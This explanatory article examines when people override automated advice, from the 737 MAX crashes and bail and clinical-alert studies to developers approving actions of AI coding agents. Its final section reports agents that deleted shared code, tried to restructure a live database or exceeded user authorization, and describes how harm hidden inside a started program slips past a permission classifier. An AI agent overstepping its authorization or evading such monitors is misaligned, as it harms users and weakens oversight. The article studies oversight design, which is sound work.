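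According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Board called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that it had never been robustly fixed. In a 2017 paper for CNAS, a security research center in Washington, John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army laboratory, described the causes as a complex mix of human and machine failures.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

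The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that acted without the pilots' approval. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large tail surface that helps control pitch. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a replacement sensor that read 21 degrees too high. From takeoff, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. Once the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down. The captain raised it with the electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after each correction. He countered it more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. The aircraft crashed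 within 12 minutes of takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed MCAS so that this did not stop it. Two switches could still cut power to the trim motor, but the pilots first had to recognize a trim failure among several other warnings.

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor, missing information in the manuals and Boeing's wrong assumptions about how pilots would respond. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested those assumptions in a simulator without reproducing the other warnings a faulty sensor would set off. Boeing therefore tested whether pilots could counter the trim, but not whether they could work out what was happening amid those warnings.

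After this crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots about the cutoff switches. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had a similar sensor failure shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa and used the switches. By then the stabilizer was pushing the nose down and the aircraft was flying very fast, with the engines still at takeoff power. The crew could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. The flight data indicate that they later restored electric power to the trim, after which MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

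MCAS acted automatically, so a pilot who did nothing let it continue, whereas a pilot who does nothing after a resolution advisory has overridden it. To override an automatic action, a person has to notice the error, identify its source and stop it before the situation becomes unrecoverable. An override that works in the first ten seconds may fail a minute later, as the manual trim wheel did.

Boeing's redesign, which the FAA approved in 2020, made overriding MCAS easier and less necessary. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree substantially. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column.

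### Why the people involved did not correct the error

The accidents differ in what prevented people from making the right choice:

| | Missing information | Missing time | Conflicting authority | Missing means to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Überlingen** | The other aircraft's opposite advisory | 36 seconds from the advisory to the collision | Controller against TCAS | No: the pilots could have climbed |
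| **Milford Haven** | The true position of the valve | Hours for the upset, seconds for each alarm | Not a main finding | No: the operators could have shut down the unit |
| **Patriot (Tornado)** | The aircraft's identity | About one minute | Not a main finding | No: the crew could have held fire |
| **737 MAX** | The existence of MCAS, in the first accident | Minutes, with repeated interruptions | Pilots and MCAS moving the same surface | Yes, in the second accident: the manual wheel was too hard to turn |

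Only the Ethiopian crew tried the prescribed override and couldn't complete it. In the other cases, people had physical control but lacked a good enough reason to use it differently. For example, a more prominent override button would not have helped the Patriot crew recognize that their target was a Tornado.

More time would have helped the Patriot crew more than the Tupolev's captain. The crew would probably have seen the classification change within moments. The captain had already heard about the contradiction and settled it in the controller's favor, so a few more seconds might only have prolonged the descent. He needed a clear rule before the flight about which instruction took priority. Such a rule takes almost no time to apply in an emergency, although it can be wrong in a particular case.

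Operators also lacked information for different reasons. The Tornado's identity was available elsewhere, so a working data link might have supplied it. At Milford Haven, the instruments showed enough to expose the faulty valve reading, but the operators had no practical way to pick it out, and another warning would have added to the 275 alarms they already had.

### Hindsight and missing cases

Investigators know how the accident ended, which makes the danger look more obvious than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this *hindsight bias* in 1975 by giving people accounts of unfamiliar historical events. People who were told the outcome rated it as more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

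The BFU rightly judged that the Boeing's crew acted correctly at Überlingen when they followed their TCAS advisory. If they had ignored it and stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below them, but they had no way of knowing that the other crew would disobey its own advisory. Pilots who learned from this accident to ignore TCAS would be less safe.

Investigators can guard against hindsight by reconstructing events from each person's position. The BFU did this when it concluded that the Tupolev captain's decision was understandable from his point of view. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU’s Überlingen Accident Report*, began by building a more detailed timeline from the perspectives of both crews and the controller. Such reconstructions help establish what each person could have known, but not what they were thinking. Everyone in the two cockpits died, so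 the captain's reasons can only be inferred.

Investigators can also disagree about how much weight to give people's actions. Ethiopia's 2022 final report on flight 302 attributed the crash to MCAS. The American and French accident agencies agreed that MCAS was a cause, but objected that Ethiopia's investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's performance. Investigators could tell from the recordings when the crew moved the switches, but not how well an average crew would have coped with the same warnings.

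Successful decisions rarely lead to an investigation, so an archive of accidents doesn't show how many accidents overrides prevented. Suppose an archive contains 15 accidents, 10 caused by mistaken overrides and 5 by following wrong advice. If corrective overrides had prevented 5 other accidents, a ban on overrides that everyone obeyed would reduce the total from 15 to 10. If they had prevented 40, the ban would raise the total to 45.

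Investigations of near misses fill part of this gap. The Swiss Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Final Report No. 1926*, for example, examines a 2005 incident between a Tupolev and an Airbus under Zurich's control. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one captain followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of the collision-avoidance system's advisory to climb. About 100 people were injured and none died. Japan's investigators published their report in July 2002, days after the same kind of conflict between a controller and an advisory led to a collision that killed 71 people over Überlingen, Germany.

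Near misses enter the record only if someone recognizes and reports them. The night before Lion Air flight 610 crashed, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them cut the power to the trim motor, and they landed safely in Jakarta. Their report to maintenance staff mentioned neither the shaking control column nor the switches they had used, and investigators reconstructed this successful override only because the next flight crashed.

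## Trials and field comparisons that measure outcomes

Accident reports and hospital logs don't show what would have happened if a person who overrode advice had followed it. Researchers call this outcome the *counterfactual* and estimate it from what happened to other people, ideally in a randomized trial. When there is no trial, they look for something else that divided people roughly at random, such as a court's shift rota or a software fault.

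### An early-warning score in 74 hospital units

CONCERN is an AI system that estimates which hospital patients are about to deteriorate. It uses the fact that nurses often watch a patient more closely before vital signs have clearly changed. *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives the example of a nurse who takes vital signs every two hours when the unit requires them every six. Another nurse might withhold a heart drug because the patient's pulse is near 60 when it is usually about 90. The software looks for such patterns in the past 24 hours of records. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that CONCERN detected deterioration nearly two days earlier than traditional methods.

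Every hour, the system scores each patient's risk of deterioration in the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red. In the trial, the score appeared on the patient list that nurses, doctors and other prescribers see when they log in. It did not interrupt them, and they could open a second screen to see what had raised it. The hospitals kept their existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient, so staff could act on a red score or ignore it.

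In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 37 units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States to display the CONCERN score and 37 to continue without it. Each hospital took part for a year between 2020 and 2022. The analysis excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025.

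| | Units with the score (33,024 stays) | Units without it (27,869 stays) | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | 36% lower risk |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | About 9% shorter |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | 7.5% lower risk |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | 25% higher risk |
| Cardiac arrests | 123 (0.4%) | 128 (0.5%) | No clear difference |

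NEJM Journal Watch reports the effect as one fewer death for every 250 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction in risk is 22 to 47 percent, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The rise in transfers suggests that the score may have helped staff recognize decline earlier and move patients to intensive care sooner.

The preprint's death figures leave out patients who died after a transfer to intensive care. The deaths, the other three kinds of event and the patients discharged alive add up exactly to the number of stays, so each stay is counted only once, under its first event, and these patients count as transfers. Transfers were more common with the score, which could make deaths look rarer, but there were too few extra transfers to explain the whole difference. At the other units' rates, the units with the score would have had about 133 more deaths and 58 fewer transfers.

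The units without the score also included more intensive care units (12, compared with nine among the units with it), and their patients had slightly more long-term illness. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for both differences. Many patients moved between the two kinds of unit, so they assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. A patient might therefore have benefited from the score for days and then died in a unit without it.

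### Why fewer deaths do not vindicate the overrides

The trial compared outcomes with and without the score. Its result reflects the quality of the score, the training staff received and how they responded to the score, including the times they saw a red score and decided to do nothing.

Suppose three hospitals each have 100 red scores in a month, and 10 of those patients will die unless staff act quickly. Staff at the first hospital respond to all 100 scores and save 10 lives. Staff at the second respond to 60, choose them perfectly, and also save 10, with 40 fewer needless responses. Staff at the third respond to 60 at random and save 6 on average. A trial against units without the score would show a benefit from the score in all three hospitals, even though the overrides were excellent in the second and led to about four deaths in the third.

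The extra transfers to intensive care are ambiguous for the same reason. Some probably saved lives and others may have been unnecessary, but we can't tell which from the totals. To measure the effect of overrides, a hospital would have to vary how freely staff can override, for example by requiring a response to every red score in some units and letting staff decide whether to respond in others.

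### A drug alert that was almost impossible to override

A trial in Philadelphia did vary this freedom. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", which made it a good candidate for a strict alert.

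*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, whose full results appeared in 2010. The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, as was already the hospital's practice. In the other group, the computer blocked the order. Prescribers could then cancel the drug the patient was already taking or call the pharmacy to argue for an exception. They could also override the block by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They did this only seven times.

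| | Order blocked | Pharmacist phones |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts, or orders that would have caused one | 194 | 148 |
| Prescriber did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes | 111 (57%) | 20 (14%) |
| Treatment delays or omissions that the researchers linked to the block | 4 | – |

The block changed prescribing far more than the phone calls did, although its effect weakened after the first three months. But four patients got a drug they needed late or not at all. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others got their warfarin one and three days late. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by these delays, but the hospital's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to stop the trial after about six of its planned seven months.

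The same board had at first raised the opposite ethical concern. It was so sure the block would work that it objected to leaving the control group without it.

About 1 in 13 of the 52 patients affected by the block had a delay or omission. If prescribers facing the block had reordered as often as the control group, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder. The actual number was 111, so the block prevented about 85 reorders, or about 21 for each delay or omission. The trial did not measure how many of those 85 would have led to serious bleeding, so Strom and Schinnar leave open whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

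For the main result, the researchers also counted following the alert as the desired response, whether or not the alert was right. A prescriber who gave up an antibiotic that the patient urgently needed counted the same as one who avoided a dangerous combination. If the researchers had measured only prescribing, the block would have looked like a clear success. Their monthly checks for delayed treatment revealed the harm.

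This is the most direct evidence in this field on the harm of removing discretion, and the alert was for a real and serious danger. A block on a less reliable alert would presumably delay more necessary treatment. The evidence is still thin, since it consists of four patients and some delays also happen in ordinary care. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. Strom told Penn Medicine that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons.

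### Judges who overruled a bail algorithm

In many American courts, an algorithm estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial, and recommends release or detention, but the judge can overrule it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overruled 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations for release and 54 percent of its recommendations for detention.

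The obstacle is that a detained defendant can't miss court or, in general, commit a new offense. When a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether the judge was right. The researchers overcame this in three steps:

1. **Hold the release rate fixed.** They compared a judge who releases 80 percent of defendants with a rule that releases the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. This separates skill at picking defendants from a general preference for leniency.
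2. **Estimate the unseen outcomes.** The court's rotating shifts assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so all the judges saw a similar mix. For each judge, the researchers plotted the share of low-scoring defendants released against the share of those released who missed court or were rearrested. They drew a line through the points and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone.
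3. **Compare each judge with the rule.** They then corrected the results for chance, since some judges had few cases.

About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm at the same release rate, and about 10 percent did better. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. About 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, although that figure is much less certain.

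The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and about 13 of those (15.9 percent) missed court or were rearrested. The researchers estimated that 14.7 would have done so if the judges had released all 100. The 17 detained defendants would therefore have added only one or two, a rate of about 9 percent. On this rough estimate, the people whom judges kept in jail were less risky than the people they released.

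The result depends on how well the line holds beyond the data. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and made the most favorable assumption about everyone else, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also doesn't seem to come from judges pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants miss court dates. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct before trial, and weighting each offense by its cost to society gave almost the same result, 91 percent.

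These judges had little chance to learn information that the algorithm didn't have. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. A doctor who examines a patient has much more information, so the 90 percent figure may be a poor guide to clinical overrides.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges did, and for defendants with similar records and risk scores. Their advantage seems to come from how they used information in the report that the algorithm ignored. The weaker judges were less likely to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more likely to release people despite warnings that did predict misconduct, such as a threat to a victim. These warnings are like the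 broken leg in Meehl's example.

Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another violent felony while on release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate did not clearly change. Such a case reveals almost nothing about the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested.

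The two groups also set different conditions for release. Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to require money. Better judges were about 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs or alcohol. If supervision itself reduces misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage came from ordering it more often, not from predicting behavior more accurately.

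Years of experience, political party and legal training did not clearly predict skill, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second. The estimates for individual judges were noisy, so the "better" group consists of everyone whom the researchers could not confidently place below the algorithm. Some of these judges were probably slightly worse than the algorithm, so the differences between the groups are tentative.

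Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection followed an algorithm's recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, when they were under more pressure to do so, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better information and were better at recognizing errors. They take reports of possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that uses government records to score the risk to the children from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was in the top range, an investigation was "mandatory", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

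The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros for facts about the family, causing the tool to display wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores it should have displayed. This let them compare calls that had the same displayed score, which was correct for some calls and wrong for others. If workers had just followed the tool, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

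When a fault made the tool display wrong scores, workers did not simply follow them. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. When the fault hid that an investigation should have been mandatory, workers investigated about as often as if the tool had displayed the right score.

Workers were worse at spotting false alarms. They investigated 66 percent of all calls marked mandatory and 57 percent of those that the fault had wrongly marked, so they overrode 43 percent of the wrong marks. If a fifth of the marks were wrong, workers also overrode about 32 percent of the right ones, a ratio of roughly 1.4 between wrong and right. By the break-even rule, overriding at that ratio helps only if fewer than about 58 percent of the marks are right, and this example assumes 80 percent.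 But a correct score is only one reason to investigate, and a worker who declined a correctly marked call may have known from the caller that the children were safe.

The workers could catch the tool's errors because they still had the caller's account and the original records, which the fault had not affected. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Someone who starts the job with the score on the screen may not become as good at reading the records. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this as an open question.

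The workers took the tool into account when it was right. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58 percent of the calls it would have marked mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 percent. They investigated around 45 percent of all calls in both periods, so they shifted their effort toward families with higher scores.

A second source supports their corrections. After an investigation, a social worker decides whether to offer the family services. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, more than half of those with too low a score led to services, compared with 15 percent of the others. But social workers may rely on the same records, and nobody has comparable information about calls that workers declined to investigate.

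### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Employers also use algorithms to recommend whom to hire. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that hired for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whom they liked. The data cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers from the period after the companies adopted the test.

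The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red applicant while passing over a yellow or green one. They measured success by how long workers stayed, because the typical worker left after 99 days and the companies paid for several weeks of training. The ratings were informative, since among workers who had left, those rated green had stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

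The companies never learned how long rejected applicants would have stayed, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers who had similar applicants but made different numbers of exceptions. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If they had made exceptions only when they knew something important that the test had missed, they should have hired better workers. They also didn't seem to be accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity, since exceptions were not associated with higher output per hour at the companies that recorded it.

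Managers were not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so other explanations remain possible. The data did not include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all declined offers would appear to have passed them over. A manager might also make many exceptions because the green applicants were unusually weak in ways the test did not measure. The researchers ran further analyses to limit both problems but could not rule them out completely.

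### How much each comparison can establish

| | Outcome that nobody observed | What the researchers used instead | Share of people who beat the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bail** (Angelova and colleagues) | What detained defendants would have done if released | Similar defendants before more lenient judges | About 10% of judges |
| **Child welfare** (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | What happened to children whose calls workers declined | The score the tool should have displayed | Not estimated |
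| **Hiring** (Hoffman and colleagues) | How long rejected applicants would have stayed | Workers hired from similar applicants by managers who made fewer exceptions | Not estimated |

Only the bail study measures whether people beat a working algorithm. The call workers beat a broken one, which is easier, and their study does not show whether they would have improved on the correct scores. It does show that people can catch a technical fault when they have a separate source of the same facts. The judges' algorithm had no such fault, so their overrides had to improve on predictions that were already fairly good.

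The hiring study reports an average across managers. That average was poor, but a few managers may still have had excellent judgment, as a few of the judges did. Frequent overrides were associated with worse decisions in hiring but not in the bail court, where better and weaker judges overrode equally often.

Research on doctors has also produced mixed results, though much of it concerns written guidelines rather than AI. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which most departures from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and many physicians' choices were no better than random. They also cite a 2022 study in which physicians and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow medication guidelines, possibly because they knew more.

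A more direct test would randomly choose whose answer to follow when a person and a system disagree. Comparing the outcomes would show how often the override was the better choice. Such a trial is ethical only when both options are acceptable, so it could compare two reasonable doses of a drug but could not withhold an antibiotic from a patient who plainly needs one. It would also have to be much larger than the Philadelphia trial, which stopped after alerts for 52 patients. If 2 percent of patients suffer a serious harm under one option and 3 percent under the other, a trial needs roughly 3,800 disagreements in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

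## Human approval of actions proposed by AI agents

In the cases so far, a system gave advice and a person acted on it. An *AI agent* is a program that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as editing files or running commands on a computer, while a person decides whether to allow them. The best-studied agents write and test software, including Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's manual mode asks the developer before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer defers to the agent by approving an action and overrides it by rejecting the action. In *auto mode*, a second AI system called a classifier reviews actions in the developer's place and blocks those it judges dangerous.

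### Prompts that carry no warning

Approval prompts, like alarms, are frequent and rarely involve danger. But an alarm sounds because a system has detected something, whereas a prompt appears before harmless and dangerous commands alike. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so seeing a prompt gives the developer no reason to think this command is riskier than the last one, and they have to find any danger unaided.

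Dangerous commands can also look like reasonable steps toward the user's goal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, and another that tried to restructure a live database.

Sometimes the text of a command doesn't reveal what it will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean`, which programmers use to delete temporary files. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

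### A test with one planted command

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports the largest experiment on approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

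The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and that testers rejected 6 that the classifier allowed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester rejected** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

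Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier caught alone. The testers rejected 15 percent of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5 percent of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, and a second check is less useful when it makes the same errors as the first.

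Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. The decline looks like alarm fatigue in hospitals, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the figures come from different people at different points and can't show whether individual testers became less careful as they tired. Testers who clicked through quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

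Because each tester reviewed only one command, the study also can't show whether about one person in seven is reliably careful or whether everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven. An employer could select careful reviewers only if the first is true.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing they valued at risk, so some may have recognized the danger and approved the command anyway. Developers who know a project well might also notice a command that doesn't belong there. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made detection easier than in ordinary work. The 13.6 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of what developers catch in practice, though the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for small differences in the setting to explain.

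Anthropic sells the product it was testing. In a commentary with the same title (2026), the programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions, but noted that it missed 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

Auto mode also did better in real use, though this evidence is less conclusive. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But developers were not randomly assigned to a mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged harmless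 sessions more often in auto mode, harm would look rarer there than it was.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

In everyday use, developers approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts. This figure alone does not show carelessness. If 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who rejected only dangerous commands would approve 99.9 percent. Developers reject 3 percent, 30 times as many as that reviewer would, so most of their rejections must have other reasons, such as an unnecessary command or a change of mind.

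The agent can also present a plan, an outline of what it intends to do, before it starts work. Developers reject 39 percent of plans. According to Anthropic, approving commands becomes a habit, while people examine other kinds of request more closely. This explanation implies that people would make better use of their authority if the software asked them only about a few important decisions.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Reading passwords and other sensitive files had the lowest share of developers who often did so, at 21 percent, and connecting to the internet or outside tools had the highest, at 36 percent. Developers therefore seem to review some of the riskier requests more closely.

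The same survey also gives reasons for doubt. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. These answers are self-reported and may be inaccurate.

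Developers may reject more plans because more plans need changing. A plan involves many choices that people have preferences about, and rejecting it is a convenient way to request a different one. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes developers and agents working out the goals of a task together before it begins. Rejection may be a normal part of that conversation. In the survey, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and only 34 percent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

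Plans are also easier to judge, since they describe in ordinary language what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents with agents and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the file contains. Developers might reject more commands if prompts described what the commands would do, even if they saw just as many prompts. Developers who ask for a plan may also be more careful than those who don't.

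A trial with professional analysts shows that people can defer heavily on a few important decisions too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) gave 50 analysts a realistic statistical task and a coding agent to help. Four decisions about the analysis each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favored. The analysts, who didn't know this, chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer.

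Both options were reasonable, so these analysts were not making errors, and an agent that argues for an option is more persuasive than one that only asks for permission. But making a decision rare and important was not enough to make their judgment independent. Nobody checked whether the rejected plans were worse than the approved ones, so the 39 percent figure does not show that people judge plans well. Researchers could settle the question by planting flaws in both plans and commands and varying how often people see each.

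### How many harmless actions the classifier blocks

The August experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks harmless ones. Anthropic had measured this in March on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of them. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorized. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

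The table applies the 0.4 percent figure and the detection rates from the August experiment to 100,000 actions. The two sets of figures come from different tests and possibly different versions of the classifier, so the results are only illustrative.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Dangerous actions | Caught by people | Caught by the classifier | Harmless actions the classifier blocks | Share of its blocks that are right |
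|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 136 | 890 | 396 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 14 | 89 | 400 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 400 | 2% |

If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, people answering 100,000 prompts would catch 14 of the 100 dangerous actions, while the classifier would catch 89 and block 400 harmless ones. By the threshold rule, those blocks are worthwhile if a missed danger is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless block. Needless blocks usually do little harm, because the agent is told why the action was blocked and tries another approach. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so most of the 400 needless blocks would not interrupt anyone.

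The classifier keeps needless blocks low by using two stages. A fast first stage blocks 8.5 percent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 percent of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsiders the actions the first one flagged, which cuts needless blocks to 0.4 percent but raises misses to 17 percent. At the same base rate, the second stage avoids about 8,100 needless blocks and lets through about 10 more dangerous actions. That is worthwhile unless a missed danger is more than about 780 times as bad as a needless block, which could be true of losing a company's customer records but plainly isn't true of a mistake in a scratch file.

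Outside tests have found higher error rates. When Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the classifier, it blocked a needed command in 3.9 percent of harmless tasks. At that rate, 100,000 actions would include about 3,900 needless blocks, and if 1 in 1,000 actions were harmful, only about 2 percent of all blocks would be correct. The researchers also built dangerous tasks in which the harm was hidden inside a program that the command started. With auto mode on, 63 percent of these tasks still ended in harm, compared with 72 percent when no one checked the commands. A classifier that reads only the text of a command such as `make clean` has the same difficulty as a person in judging what it will do.

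*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier checks some of the agent's actions, on requests that left the scope of the task deliberately unclear. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that needless blocks rose from 9.2 percent in low-risk cases to 34.8 percent in high-risk ones. Of 253 actions that changed something, 93 never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets the agent edit a project's files without a check. Ambiguous cases will produce more errors than ordinary work, but they are also where a developer might most want a second opinion.

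### Dividing the work between people and classifiers

For frequent, routine commands, the evidence favors an automated check over a permission prompt. Many developers have already stopped reviewing these commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created rules that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. Without an automated check, these developers would probably run such commands with no review.

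People still have information that the classifier lacks, especially about what they meant. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a developer who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the change's shared history. The developer can easily say whether they agreed, provided they notice that the question has come up. It is therefore better for approval prompts to ask about goals, scope and irreversible steps than about the wording of each command.

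The timing of approval requests also matters. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 people in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task time by about 14 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. Having people review a full record of the agent's actions is less promising. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed small but important errors in such records.

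A person who can dismiss the classifier's blocks with one click might undo much of its benefit. If developers approved blocked commands as often as the testers did, 76 of the 89 dangerous actions caught in the example above would still run. Developers would probably be more careful than the testers, since a block is a real warning, but the experiment did not test this. Auto mode makes some overrides harder for this reason. The classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, so a developer who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

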